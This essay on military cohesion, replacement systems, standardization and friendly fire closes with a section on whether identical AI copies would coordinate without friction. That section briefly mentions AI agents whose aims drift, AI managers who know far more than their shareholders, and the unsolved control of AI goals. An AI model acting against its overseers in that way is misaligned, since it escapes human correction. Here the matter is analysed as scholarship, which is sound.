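The sociologist Samuel Stouffer, who directed the army's surveys of soldiers, asked replacements how long they had taken to feel that they belonged. According to Towell, 14 per cent said after the first day, 33 per cent after a few days and 18 per cent after the first week. About two-thirds therefore felt they belonged within a week, much sooner than the system's critics would predict. The figure is probably too high, because a survey of men still serving in a unit misses those who became casualties in their first days there.

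### The case for the German system

The German army, by contrast, sent replacements to the front in groups, led by officers of the division they were joining. Each division drew its recruits from a battalion in its home district. Where possible, they joined while the division was out of the line.

In *Cohesion and Disintegration in the Wehrmacht in World War II*, the American sociologists Shils and Janowitz (1948) used interrogations of prisoners to explain why German soldiers had fought on when the war was clearly lost. They attributed this mainly to the squad and platoon. A man was likely to keep fighting as long as he felt he belonged to this small group and could identify with its leader. Even in the last month of the war, many deserters said they had left only after their comrades approved.

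The historian Martin van Creveld developed the argument in *Fighting Power* (1982). He thought the German army was built around the social and psychological needs of the individual soldier, while the American army put administrative efficiency first. Writers who agreed with him could cite Trevor Dupuy, a retired colonel who fitted a mathematical model to 81 engagements from 1943 and 1944. After allowing for numbers, terrain, air power and whether a side was attacking, Dupuy estimated that the Germans produced 20 per cent more fighting power per man than the British and Americans.

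That estimate depends heavily on how the model weights each factor. John Sloan Brown, a historian and army officer, objected that the model exaggerated the help the Americans got from aircraft and artillery. He also thought it undervalued the benefit of defending, which the Germans were doing in 65 of the 78 battles in one version of the data. Even a real German advantage of 20 per cent could have come from experience or training as easily as from the replacement system.

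Omer Bartov, a historian of the German army, argues that on the Eastern Front the small groups did not last long enough to explain the army's endurance. By November 1941, five months into the invasion of the Soviet Union, the infantry there had lost half its men. Germany then used most of its replacements to form new divisions, and the few who reached the old divisions were too mixed to form new groups. Bartov attributes much of the army's endurance to Nazi ideology. Fear also played a part, since the army executed 15,000 of its own soldiers on the Eastern Front. Shils and Janowitz estimated that 10 to 15 per cent of enlisted men were convinced Nazis, but they considered ideology secondary.

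### Hürtgen Forest, November 1944

Rush's *Hell in Hürtgen Forest* compares the two systems by following the 22nd Infantry Regiment, which fought through the forest on the German border in November 1944. The regiment took very heavy losses, absorbed individual replacements and kept attacking. The Germans facing it merged exhausted units into newly arrived ones. According to a review of the book, the men in these merged units did not identify with their new unit, and their officers knew neither them nor the ground.

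On this account, the American system preserved the regiment but let its small groups break up. A new rifleman knew nobody, but he joined an organization that still had its own headquarters, supply and habits. The 22nd belonged to the 4th Division, which lost 35,545 men in 1944 and 1945, or 252 per cent of its strength, and was still fighting at the end of the war. Rush thinks "a common aim and common circumstances" can hold men together even if they haven't served together for long.

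The evidence is uneven, since few German records of the battle survive. The German system had largely broken down by then, and most of its replacements were too old, too young or too sick, or had just come from rear units. Rush shows that individual replacement could keep a regiment in action, but his case is weaker evidence of how a well-supplied German system would have done.

### Individual tours in Vietnam

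In Korea, and then more strictly in Vietnam, the army also sent each man home on his own date, to spare soldiers the breakdowns of the previous war. In Vietnam, nearly every soldier left a year to the day after he arrived.

The policy seems to have achieved that aim. In 1968 psychiatric cases made up 6 per cent of medical evacuations from Vietnam, compared with about 23 per cent in the Second World War. The fixed date was not the only reason for the difference, since fighting was more intermittent in Vietnam and the troops had more rest and hot meals.

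But it also kept units inexperienced. Men needed about two months to learn the job and became very cautious about two months before they left. If arrivals are spread evenly over the year, a third of a unit is always in one of these two periods, even without casualties. Officers changed faster, because the army usually moved them out of command after six months. A soldier normally served under three company commanders in his year. Studies in 1965 and 1966 found that in sizeable firefights, battalions whose commanders had stayed longer than six months had two-thirds the casualty rate of the others.

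Individual rotation, which critics later blamed for the desertion, drug use and attacks on officers near the end of the war, does not explain their timing well. The rotation rule was the same throughout, but the sociologist Charles Moskos, who interviewed soldiers in Vietnam, found fairly good morale and cohesion from 1965 to 1967 and widespread breakdown only from 1970 to 1972. Towell puts more weight on poor junior leadership and on the loss of any purpose once the United States had decided to withdraw. Moskos thought rotation helped morale while the war seemed winnable and damaged it afterwards, when nobody wanted to be the last man killed.

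### Keeping companies together: COHORT

In the early 1980s General Edward Meyer, the army's chief of staff, tried keeping soldiers together instead of replacing them one by one. COHORT, short for Cohesion, Operational Readiness and Training, put 100 to 180 recruits into one company for basic training. Officers and sergeants then joined them, and the company was supposed to stay together for three years and then dissolve.

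The Walter Reed Army Institute of Research surveyed COHORT soldiers and a comparison group. The best-controlled part of its evaluation, reported in *Unit Manning System* (Vaitkus, 1994), compared nine COHORT companies in Europe with nine ordinary companies from the same battalions, so each pair shared a base, a type of unit and a battalion commander. About 400 junior soldiers from the COHORT companies and about 285 from the ordinary companies responded.

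| Survey answer | COHORT | Ordinary companies |
|---|---|---|
| People in this company feel very close to each other | 55% | 25% |
| I really know the people I work with very well | 70% | 49% |
| People really look out for each other in my company | 40% | 22% |
| The level of training in this company is very high | 53% | 39% |
| In a war, I would want the men I regularly work with | 53% | 43% |
| In a war, I would rather go with another squad | 16% | 29% |

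The test statistic for the first item implies a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for a survey of this kind. The difference was only about 0.2 on whether soldiers wanted to go to war with the men they worked with. COHORT soldiers knew their squad mates better and felt closer to them than other soldiers did, but they did not like them any better, and they did not have significantly more confidence in their officers, sergeants or weapons.

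Soldiers in the next six companies to reach Europe were also closer to one another than those in the paired companies, though the difference was smaller. But they rated their company commanders lower on all twenty qualities in the questionnaire, including fairness, courage and skill. Some said they were brothers and that the army treated them like dogs. Vaitkus thinks these companies had mostly been unlucky in their officers. With poor leadership, the closer ties no longer made men more willing to go to war with their unit.

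Closer ties among soldiers were COHORT's only consistent advantage across all the surveys. These ties weakened over the three years but remained stronger than in ordinary companies. COHORT had mainly kept the privates together. Only some of the sergeants stayed, and officers came and went as before.

Nobody established whether COHORT companies fought better. A panel that oversaw the programme advised the researchers not to try to measure resilience in battle. The army collected training results, but it had not scored group exercises in a way that allowed comparison. Most battalion commanders thought their COHORT company was more skilful in the field. One complained that its barracks were untidy and its soldiers were too close to one another, but admitted that on an alert the privates loaded the vehicles before their sergeants arrived from home, and the company was always first to move out.

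### Why COHORT ended

In 1985 the army organized the whole 7th Infantry Division in California using the COHORT model. Towell describes a spectacular first year, when commanders compared their units with the elite Rangers. In the second year the army asked the division to test a new structure, stay ready for rapid deployment, rebuild a neglected base and put on demonstrations for visitors. Training suffered, and many leaders fell back on bullying.

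Bad leadership also caused more trouble in close companies. The researchers wrote that "an injury to one was perceived as an injury to all", so one unfair punishment could turn a whole company against its officers. Soldiers who had mastered an exercise together wanted a harder one, and some sergeants had nothing more to teach them. The army had chosen many of those sergeants carelessly. Commanders in the division had dismissed about one in three of their senior company and platoon sergeants, some of whom had known histories of alcoholism or physical incapacity.

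COHORT never covered more than about a tenth of the army. Other units had to give up experienced leaders and take on extra chores to support it, and their soldiers resented this. Robert Elton, a former head of army personnel, said, "We appeared to be destroying cohesion in order to create it." From 1987 most units with the COHORT label stayed together for a year or less, and the army suspended the programme in 1995.

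The 1989 invasion of Panama allowed a rough comparison in combat, because both stabilized and ordinary battalions took part. Army researchers reported that both kinds adapted well to urban fighting and police work they had not trained for. But the fighting was short, and in a long war a stabilized company would also have needed replacements for its dead and wounded.

### Who deserted from the Union army

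The American Civil War provides better evidence on whether it matters who serves together. Companies often came from one town or county, but some were much more mixed than others, and the army recorded who deserted. Costa and Kahn's *Cowards and Heroes* (2003) found that the make-up of a soldier's company predicted his loyalty better than ideology or morale did.

For their later book, *Heroes and Cowards*, the economists Costa and Kahn used the life histories of 35,000 white and 6,000 black Union soldiers. About 10 per cent of the Union army deserted, according to Hamilton College. A reviewer on the publisher's page reports that desertion was up to four times as high in the less tightly knit companies. Differences in age and occupation mattered especially, according to a passage in Marginal Revolution's 2008 post on the book.

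Prisoners of war showed a similar pattern. Nearly 40 per cent of the Union prisoners at the Confederate camp at Andersonville died. Popular Science (2009) reports that an Irish-born prisoner's chance of survival rose from 60 to 64 per cent if he had 15 men from his old company with him, and to 90 per cent if those men were also Irish. Shared origins seem to have helped much more than serving in the same company.

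These are correlations, and men did not join companies at random. A man who enlisted with his neighbours may have been more committed from the start. He also knew that news of his desertion would reach home, so some of what looks like affection may be fear of disgrace. Desertion is also only one part of performance, because a company can stay together and still fight badly. But the sample is very large, and the result suggests a problem with assigning men by job classification alone, since two riflemen with identical training could affect a company's loyalty quite differently depending on who was already in it.

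### Liking one another and wanting the same thing

Psychologists distinguish social cohesion, or how much the members of a group like one another, from task cohesion, or their commitment to a shared goal. Robert MacCoun, Elizabeth Kier and Aaron Belkin argued in *Does Social Cohesion Determine Motivation in Combat?* (2006) that task cohesion is what matters for military performance. They were responding to a study of American soldiers in Iraq in 2003 that had stressed emotional bonds. In their view, soldiers can work together well without being friends, and a group of close friends may agree to do as little as possible.

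Towell summarizes an analysis of 49 studies from 1952 to 1992 that also complicates the case for bonding. Cohesive groups performed better, but the effect of success on cohesion seemed stronger than the reverse. If so, good platoons are close partly because they perform well.

This view is fairly favorable to individual replacement, since a stranger can share a goal on his first day. Rush's "common aim" is close to task cohesion. But the distinction is less clear in combat, where a man has to believe that the others will come back for him. Shared goals alone also don't easily explain Costa and Kahn's findings, since Union companies with very different desertion rates were fighting for the same cause.

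### Moving in step

Drill may itself create some of these bonds, as the historian William McNeill suggested in *Keeping Together in Time* (1995), drawing on his memory of basic training in Texas in 1941. His unit had little equipment, so it marched for hours. To his surprise, he enjoyed it and felt larger than himself, as part of something shared. He called the effect "muscular bonding" and thought it helped explain how early modern armies could turn poor recruits from different places into loyal regiments. On this view, Maurice's daily exercises bonded men to each other as well as teaching them to load.

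In 2009 the psychologists Scott Wiltermuth and Chip Heath tested the idea in *Synchrony and Cooperation*. In the first of three experiments, students walked around a campus in groups of three, either in step or at their own pace. Each group then played a game in which everyone did best if all chose a high number, but anyone who chose high lost out if another member chose low. Those who had walked in step chose higher numbers. In the other two, students sang and moved cups in time to music. Those who kept time with one another again cooperated more, even when they could have earned more by acting selfishly.

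Later research has made the result look less secure. In 2016 Miriam Rennung and Anja Göritz combined 60 experiments and found a medium-sized average effect on friendly attitudes and behaviour, which by convention means about half a standard deviation. But the effect depended partly on whether the experimenters knew which group was which. In 2022 S. Atwood, Adena Schachner and Samuel Mehr reported that most published studies had not controlled for this properly, and that several replications with better controls had failed. They also described the experiments to people who had not taken part, and these people's guesses about how synchrony would make them feel closely matched the published results. Participants may therefore have been responding to what they expected.

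The laboratory evidence therefore gives McNeill only weak support. In the experiments, strangers tapped together for a few minutes, which is much milder than marching for months with the same company. Soldiers who train together also share meals, punishments and fatigue, and nobody has separated the effects of these from the effect of keeping a shared rhythm in a real army.

Drill teaches common movements that let any trained man take any place in the line, but if McNeill is even partly right, practising them day after day may also attach him to the men beside him. The stronger this attachment, the more an army loses when it moves him. The loss would be smaller if he bonded quickly with anyone who could keep step. Most of Stouffer's replacements felt at home within about a week, which suggests that some attachment can form fast. The case of the Irish prisoners at Andersonville suggests that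 the strongest kind depends on more than having served together.

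## Standard procedures and allied standardization since 1945

An American replacement in 1944 usually knew nobody in his new company. After the war, armies wrote down much more of their routine work so that such a man would at least know the company's procedures. The Western allies also expected to fight together from the first day of any new war, so they tried to agree on common procedures.

### From battle drills to allied agreements

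Modern standardization works at several levels. At the platoon level, the US Army has battle drills, which are rehearsed responses. If a platoon walks into an ambush at close range, the soldiers under fire shoot back, throw grenades and charge through the ambushers without waiting for an order, while those outside the ambush fire in support. The drill covers perhaps the first minute, after which the platoon leader has to decide what to do.

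A unit's standard operating procedures cover slower work, such as how crews pack a vehicle or who guards a headquarters at night. Battalions normally write their own, so two battalions can share a doctrine and still differ in many small ways. Report formats fix the order of information. An American soldier who sees the enemy reports their number, activity, location and unit, the time, and their equipment. If he leaves out the time, the listener notices and asks for it.

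NATO, the Western alliance founded in 1949, defines standardization as developing the concepts, doctrines and procedures that give forces the "compatibility, interchangeability or commonality" they need to act together. Allies can act together without identical equipment. A Spanish fighter can refuel from a British tanker if the hose fits and both crews follow the same steps.

The allies record such arrangements in standardization agreements, or STANAGs, which are separate documents from the standards they cover. NATO's *AAP-03, Edition K, Version 1* requires approval of the task, approval to begin ratification and approval to issue the result. A public list by NATO (2020) contained 969 current standards, on subjects ranging from ammunition to intelligence sharing.

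The allies are less alike than the number suggests. According to the entry for *standardimisleping* (standardization agreement) in an Estonian database of military terms on Sõnaveeb, a country can accept a standard in part or with reservations. It can also ratify an agreement without implementing it if it lacks the means. An officer planning an operation with an ally therefore has to find out which standards that ally actually follows.

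### What a call for fire saves

Artillery crews usually cannot see their target, so they depend on an observer who can. In the American procedure, which other NATO armies largely share, he sends his request by radio in three short parts:

1. He says who is calling whom and what kind of fire he wants: "Hammer, this is Anvil, adjust fire, over."
2. He gives the location: "Grid one eight zero five one three, over."
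3. He describes the target: "Infantry platoon in the open, over."

The gunners repeat each part back. The observer speaks 21 words and the gunners another 21, so at two words a second the exchange takes 21 seconds.

Much of the time saved comes from using words with agreed meanings. Without the term "adjust fire", the observer might need 16 words instead of two: "Could you fire a few rounds at them and let us correct from where they land?" He also doesn't have to specify ordinary high-explosive shells, because the gunners will use them unless he asks for something else. But the format probably saves more time by preventing questions. If a frightened observer reports thirty men near a crossroads without saying which crossroads, the gunners have to ask.

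Corrections work the same way. "Right one hundred, add two hundred" means the shells should land 100 metres further right and 200 metres further away, as the observer sees it. The guns may be several kilometres from the observer and facing a different direction, so the gunners convert the correction, and neither side has to know exactly what the other sees.

The format requires the observer to give a location but does not ensure that it is correct. If he reads the last three figures as 531 instead of 513, the gunners will repeat the wrong number and the shells will land 1.8 kilometres from the target. The Washington Post reported in 2002 that a similar mistake had misdirected an air strike in Afghanistan in December 2001. An American controller changed the battery in his satellite receiver, which then displayed his own position. He passed on those coordinates, and the bomb killed three American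 soldiers and several Afghan allies.

### The Black Hawks, 14 April 1994

Two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in clear weather over northern Iraq on 14 April 1994, killing all 26 people on board. TWZ's *Tragic friendly fire incidents are nothing new in modern air warfare* ranks it as the deadliest friendly fire incident involving American military aircraft since the Cold War. All four aircraft belonged to Operation Provide Comfort, a coalition force that protected the Kurds and kept Iraqi aircraft out of a no-fly zone. All its aircrews had to read the same two-volume Airspace Control Order. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed the Air Force's investigation in *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), the fullest official account.

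The helicopters carried American, British, French and Turkish officers and Kurdish representatives. They stopped at Zakhu, just inside the zone, and then flew deeper into it. The crew of an AWACS, a radar aircraft that directs other aircraft, knew the helicopters had left Zakhu. About an hour after the helicopters had entered the zone, the F-15s arrived to search it for hostile aircraft, and their radar picked up something flying low and slowly.

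The lead pilot queried the contact electronically and got no consistent reply. He reported it to the AWACS twice, and nobody told him about the Black Hawks. Each fighter then made a single pass, at a speed, height and distance that made the pilot unlikely to see the helicopters' markings. The leader took them for Hinds, Russian helicopters that Iraq flew, and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "Tally two". He later testified that he meant only that he could see two helicopters. Each pilot then fired one missile.

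The Air Force investigators blamed a chain of events that began with unclear guidance from the task force's headquarters and ended with the pilots' misidentification. An official who knew the investigation told GAO that the chain involved more than 130 separate mistakes.

### Practical drift

In his book *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, an army officer with a doctorate in organizational behaviour, saw a pattern behind these mistakes that he called practical drift, the "slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Units adapt common rules to their own daily work. Each adaptation makes sense locally, and the units do not notice that their practices have diverged until they have to act together.

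Several of the best examples come from Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*.

| Common rule or plan | Local practice | Reason for it | Effect on 14 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters search the zone before anyone else enters | Helicopters could enter first | They flew to Zakhu very often | The F-15 pilots, who did not know of the exception, expected no friendly aircraft |
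| Aircraft change radio frequency inside the zone | Helicopters kept the frequency used on the way there | They lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios | The helicopter crews could not hear the fighters |
| A separate AWACS controller handles aircraft inside the zone | The controller for the route there kept the helicopters | They usually stayed near the border | The controller inside the zone was not following them |
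| A daily order lists flight times | It said "as required" for the helicopters | Their work changed from day to day | The F-15 pilots had no times to check |

One F-16 squadron had obtained the helicopters' schedule for itself, because its pilots sometimes flew low enough to meet them. The F-15s normally flew higher, so their squadron had not done the same. The commander of the task force flew with the F-16s, saw the helicopter times at their briefings and assumed that every squadron had them.

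These arrangements had caused no major accident in over 1,000 days and 50,000 flying hours. Each unit could see that its own shortcut worked, but nobody was checking how the shortcuts combined. Ten local adaptations already make 45 possible pairs, though most may never matter. After 1749, Austria had guarded against a simpler form of this problem by sending generals to inspect the regiments every year.

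Drift does not fully explain the shootdown. The order required pilots to report an unidentified aircraft to a particular officer aboard the AWACS, who could have stopped the attack. According to GAO, officials said this rule was meant to slow encounters down. About a week before the shootdown, F-15 pilots had at first ignored that officer's instruction to break off another interception, and their director of operations had reminded the squadron that the officer's word was final. The pilots who shot down the Black Hawks still did not report the helicopters to him. Officials attributed this to poor discipline and saw no reason for the pilots to have hurried. One suggested that rivalry with the F-16 pilots had made them eager to shoot.

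Leveson and colleagues also question Snook's explanation for why one controller did not hand the helicopters over to the other. Snook blamed a broken computer terminal, which had interfered with communication between the two, but Leveson and colleagues reply that the first controller would normally have kept the helicopters anyway. This makes drift more important to the explanation, because the crew would have followed the unwritten routine even with working equipment.

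Within a day commanders began to fix the coordination problems between the units. They added helicopter times to the daily order and gave the Black Hawks radios that could reach the fighters. They also had white stripes painted on the rotor blades to make the helicopters easier to recognize from above.

### The same doctrine in the desert

The US Army's National Training Center, at Fort Irwin in the Californian desert, provides better evidence than a single accident of how often common procedures fail. In the 1980s battalions went there to fight mock battles, with lasers instead of bullets, against a resident force that imitated a Soviet regiment. The visiting battalions had the same doctrine and broadly similar equipment, and faced the same opponent on the same ground.

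*Applying the National Training Center Experience* (Goldsmith and Hodges, 1987) used the centre's written reports on 113 battles fought by 17 visiting task forces, which were battalions with tanks, infantry and other attachments. It recorded whether the attacker had found the enemy's positions beforehand and whether the attack succeeded. The visitors won nine of 13 attacks with good reconnaissance and four of 50 with poor reconnaissance. The centre's resident opposing force won 26 of 28 attacks with good reconnaissance and none of five without it.

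For a second sample, the centre's own observers filled in cards on 63 attacks by 14 task forces and rated each attack from one, a failure, to five, a success. They gave 13 per cent of the attacks a one, 38 per cent a two, 26 per cent a three, 23 per cent a four and none a five. Despite the common doctrine, nearly every task force performed better in some attacks than in others, so the results cannot have depended only on which battalions were good.

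Timely planning seems to have helped. In deliberate attacks, which units had the most time to prepare for, eight of the 13 with a timely reconnaissance plan earned a four, compared with three of the 27 without one.

Good reconnaissance and success were very strongly linked, but the same reports and observers rated both. An observer who had just watched an attack collapse may have judged the scouting more harshly. The resident force's results are also hard to compare with the visitors', because it knew the ground and practised constantly. Its scouts told every member of a vehicle's crew the plan, and its commanders said they would ask to delay an attack if reconnaissance had failed.

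Even good information went out of date. In one case the resident force's hidden observers had located all the defending companies by mid-afternoon. The defenders then made several important changes to their positions and killed the scouts sent to update the information, and the resident force's attack failed.

The visitors tended to fail in the same ways. They found the enemy's main positions and obstacles only about half the time. In about three-quarters of the battles, their scouts failed to avoid the enemy, and on average they lost roughly half their vehicles. Engineers joined the reconnaissance for many attacks, but units still seldom opened a path through the obstacles beforehand.

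The other recurring weakness was synchronization, or getting tanks, infantry, engineers and artillery fire to the right place at the right time. The French methodical battle had tried to achieve this with phase lines and a strict timetable. American staffs had more freedom but often used it badly. In *Battalion-Level Command and Control at the National Training Center*, Grossman (1994) found that they had trouble making adequate plans, managing preparations and influencing a battle once it had begun. Goldsmith and Hodges noticed that task forces rarely told anyone to mark the attack route or check whether the ground would bear vehicles. They suspected that this made it harder to keep units moving together, but their data could not show whether it did.

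So many similar failures suggest a common cause. Goldsmith and Hodges found that the main battalion manual put little emphasis on reconnaissance in the attack and gave little guidance on planning it. The courses for the officers and sergeants concerned also spent little time on it. If that explains the results, the battalions were making a correlated error, because they had all learned from texts with the same gap. But scouting is also difficult against an opponent who knows every valley, and a better manual would not have changed that.

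TRADOC, the army's training and doctrine command, also found that most brigades and task forces at the centre could not carry out reconnaissance or stop the enemy's. *Heavy Brigade Offensive*, an officer's study, reports that ten years of improvements to the brigades' ability to scout had not significantly raised their success rate. The study counted reconnaissance as successful only if the commander got the information in time to act on it, so success also depended on the staff who requested the information and passed it on.

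### Biddle and the way armies fight

The American political scientist Stephen Biddle argues in *Military Power* (2004) that differences of this kind decide wars. He thinks force employment, the way an army uses its troops and weapons, explains the outcome of land battles better than numbers or technology. Since about 1917, he says, firepower has been deadly enough to destroy any force that exposes itself. Armies survive it by using what he calls the modern system, in which small units spread out, use cover and move while others fire to keep the enemy's heads down. Defenders arrange their positions in depth and keep reserves.

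Biddle chose battles in which the usual explanations predict the wrong result. In March 1918 the Germans broke through British lines with weapons that had failed to break the Western Front for three years. In Operation Goodwood, in July 1944, the British had heavy bomber support and far more tanks than the Germans, but could not break through a deep defence.

By March 1918 British headquarters had adopted the German idea of defence in depth, but the army had not mastered it. Commanders kept too many men near the front, where the opening bombardment and the first assault caught them. In Biddle's account, an army gains little from a common doctrine that its units can't carry out. The results from Fort Irwin support this, because visiting battalions with the same weapons and manuals performed very differently. They are weaker evidence on how force employment compares with technology, since the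 battalions' equipment hardly varied.

The most serious weakness in Biddle's argument is that skill is hard to measure. A historian can count tanks before a battle, but usually judges how skilfully an army used them after learning who won. He can then find faults in the loser's conduct that he would have overlooked in the winner's. The large datasets on past battles did not measure force employment directly, so Biddle had to test its effect indirectly and rely heavily on a few cases. The Gulf War of 1991 is especially hard to interpret. Biddle stresses Iraqi mistakes, such as piling sand around tanks, which revealed their positions and could not stop a shell. But the Iraqis had also endured more than five weeks of bombing, which may have greatly affected how they fought.

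### Ukraine's brigades

While fighting a war, Ukraine has had to build units that can work together, with foreign help that was far from uniform. Britain began a basic course for Ukrainian recruits in the summer of 2022, and more than a dozen countries sent instructors. The European Union started its own training mission that November, and American instructors began training whole battalions in Germany in January 2023. These programmes trained large numbers of soldiers quickly, but a brigade's training and equipment depended on which countries had agreed to help it.

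American documents leaked in spring 2023 listed nine Ukrainian brigades that Western countries were training and equipping for that summer's offensive. The 47th Brigade received American Bradley fighting vehicles and trained in Germany. The 21st had Swedish vehicles. The 82nd combined American Strykers, German Marders and British Challenger tanks, so one brigade needed three nations' manuals and spare parts. In early June the 47th and the 33rd attacked south of the town of Orikhiv and lost many vehicles in the minefields.

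Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute interviewed Ukrainian units for *Stormbreak* (2023) and found that brigades had too few trained staff officers to coordinate large-scale attacks. They recommended training that would improve the tools and structures Ukrainians already used. They thought teaching NATO methods was less useful because those methods were designed for armies organized differently. Staff officers who learn an alliance's planning process abroad may return to a headquarters that does not use it.

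The analysts Michael Kofman and Rob Lee, who also visited the front, put more weight on experience. In *Perseverance and Adaptation* (2023) they argued that Ukraine might have done better to give more of the new equipment to veteran brigades. The Washington Post reported that 70 per cent of the soldiers in one of the leading brigades had never been in combat. The offensive doesn't show the effect of mixed procedures alone, because the new brigades were also inexperienced, short of air support and attacking through some of the densest minefields in Europe since 1945.

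A unit trained mainly by one country could fail as well. In autumn 2024 France trained and equipped a large part of Ukraine's new 155th Brigade. At the end of the year the Ukrainian journalist Yurii Butusov reported that some 1,700 of its soldiers had left without permission, about 50 of them while in France. He also reported that the army had repeatedly moved men from the brigade to other units and replaced them with new conscripts. Common instruction was of little use because the brigade's members kept changing.

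The allies and Ukraine later tried to deal with both problems. In July 2024 the allies agreed to set up a NATO command in Wiesbaden to coordinate training and equipment deliveries. Ukraine lengthened its own basic course to about a month and a half. In February 2025 NATO and Ukraine opened a joint centre in Bydgoszcz, Poland, to study the lessons of the war, so allied procedures could now change in response to Ukrainian ones.

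Ukraine also began to reorganize its command in early 2025. Until then, temporary headquarters had controlled most brigades at the front, and the army had often lent battalions to other brigades. Under the new system, permanent corps would each command several brigades, so a battalion could expect to work with the same neighbouring units and staff. Ukraine built some of the corps around its most successful brigades, including the 3rd Assault Brigade and Azov, which had developed their own training. Their methods could then spread to weaker units without the whole army first having to agree on them.

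The effect of the new corps is hard to isolate because the fighting was changing at the same time. Early in 2025, Watling and Reynolds estimated that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed. This is evidence against the view that technology matters little, although crews still survived longer if they dispersed and hid. Ukraine was also short of infantry, and a corps commander whose brigades are half empty may have to break up battalions again despite the new organization.

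## The argument that identical AI copies would coordinate without friction

Ukraine and its allies had to bring different people, vehicles and habits under common procedures. An AI developer, by contrast, can make thousands of exact copies of a trained model and run them at once. Several writers expect such copies to avoid most of the coordination problems of human organizations.

### Copy clans, superorganisms and automated firms

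The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), argues that large human groups are inefficient because it is nearly impossible to give all their members the same purpose. A "copy clan", his term for a group of identical or almost identical programs with a common goal, would avoid this problem. A billion copies might also synchronize their databases periodically, so that each knew everything any of them had learned in the previous hour.

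Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers software that imitates a particular human brain, a technology that does not yet exist. An organization could test one such emulation exhaustively for loyalty, save it, and make as many copies as it needed. Shulman imagines an "ideologically uniform military, bureaucracy, and police force" staffed this way. Because experience might change the copies' values, each would work for a short time before a fresh copy of the same saved state replaced it, whereas the US Army of 1944 replaced a rifleman with a different person.

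Dwarkesh Patel makes the boldest version of the claim in his essay *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025). He imagines AI systems that can do almost anything a person can, and a Google in which copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replace all 30,000 middle managers. Such a firm would have no principal-agent problem, which arises when people acting for an organization pursue their own aims. The copies would share their models' internal states directly instead of putting thoughts into words, so there would be "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". Patel was only 25 per cent sure that his essay roughly described how such firms would work.

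All three concern only one part of what Clausewitz meant by friction, the resistance that people on the same side offer one another, which he first complained about in 1806. A copied general would still face fog, bad roads and an enemy with plans of his own.

In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) argues that digital minds could be copied quickly, cooperate perfectly, communicate better and transfer skills to one another. He warns that all of these except copying depend to some degree on such minds being easy to understand and modify. To coordinate without friction, copies would need the same skills and aims, an accurate idea of what the others will do, and better communication channels than people have.

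### The same skills

Copies of one model have the same skills when they start work. Equal skill would have helped Maurice's musketeers, since one slow loader could delay every rank. It would also have helped the American divisions of 1944, whose new riflemen had anything from six to seventeen weeks of infantry training.

The premise is weaker once the copies divide the work, because specialized copies share an origin but are no longer identical. Bostrom suggests sending one copy to learn accounting and another to learn electrical engineering. Patel expects highly specialized "distilled" copies, which learn from a larger model and cost less to run.

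The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Shulman On Superorgs*, his reply to Shulman, that once copies have adapted to different tasks, there may be no easy way to merge them into one mind that keeps all their adaptations. An organization could instead keep returning to one standard version, but the copy that does best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. Patel expects merging to work, through written summaries, shared internal states or direct changes to the model. Much of what he describes depends on merging, because without it his firm would have to choose between specialists and identical workers, as armies do.

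### The same aims

Copying a mind does not ensure that the copies want the same thing. Bostrom explains in a note that if Bob is selfish, a copy of Bob is selfish too, but each cares about himself. Two agents share a goal only if the goal does not refer to whoever holds it. Bostrom therefore says that a group is a superorganism because its members are fully committed to a common goal, and that they need not be copies. His copy clan has a common goal because he defines it that way. Creating members with that commitment requires at least a partial solution to the problem of controlling what an AI system wants.

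Different assignments can also give copies different aims. If a firm tells one copy to cut spending and another to make a product succeed, they may well argue as human managers do, unless each puts the firm's results above its own assignment. In 1806 Brunswick took troops from Hohenlohe, apparently out of jealousy. Two copies of a selfless general would not have been jealous, but each would have known his own front best and might still have believed that he needed the battalions more.

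Agents who agree with one another can still disagree with the people they work for, as soldiers in some COHORT companies did with their officers. Patel similarly expects a worse principal-agent problem in the firm he describes, between AI managers who would know everything and shareholders who would know almost nothing.

Hanson doubts that copies would coordinate much better even if they had common aims. He writes that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination", since many other things affect how well agents work together. He also thinks contracts and property rights already provide most of the benefits Shulman hopes for, at low cost. But he concedes that copies of one highly trained worker would find it easier to agree on values and could coordinate "a bit better" as a result.

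### Knowing what another copy will do

A copy can predict what another will do by asking what it would do in the other's place. The prediction is reliable only if the copy knows the instructions, messages and observations in the other's context. Hoffmann and Ludendorff reached the same answer in August 1914 because they were looking at the same problem, whereas Kluck and Bülow were looking at different problems at the Marne.

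AI agents already face this problem on a small scale. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) describes how several instances of Anthropic's Claude can get in each other's way when editing the same code. Anthropic avoided some of these problems in its research tool with hand-written instructions that gave certain agents fixed roles, such as searching or handling citations, and set how many agents to start. Epoch AI expects developers to replace such rules by training models to coordinate. On that view, identical copies would still need practice working together, much as Austrian regiments with a common regulation still needed annual camps.

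Even perfect prediction may not help if the copies have to do different things. Suppose ten copies face ten equally useful tasks and cannot communicate. If they reason identically from identical information, they all choose the same task and the other nine remain undone. If each chooses independently at random, they cover about 6.5 tasks on average. If each has a different number from one to ten and takes the task with that number, they cover all ten.

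Armies had the same problem with drilled soldiers and solved it by numbering platoons. Every Prussian soldier learned the same movements, but his platoon's place in the line determined when he fired. AI copies can easily use numbers too, but someone has to assign them, and reassign them when the tasks change.

Experiments give some support to both sides. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models from the same family coordinated better without communicating, although people did better on one of the tasks. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), one model got stuck in loops reasoning about what the others in its group were thinking.

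### Better channels

A message is useful only if somebody sends it, the receiver understands it, and it arrives in time. Copying helps most with understanding. Sotala attributes misunderstandings to people attaching the same words to different concepts, which copies would do much less. A wingman who was a copy of the lead pilot might have known that "Tally two" would sound like confirmation that the helicopters over Iraq were hostile. But the radar crew that knew about the Black Hawks did not tell the fighter pilots, and a shared vocabulary could not have fixed that. Sending also mattered in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), where some models coordinated almost every time and others hardly ever, depending mainly on whether the agents wrote anything in their shared store.

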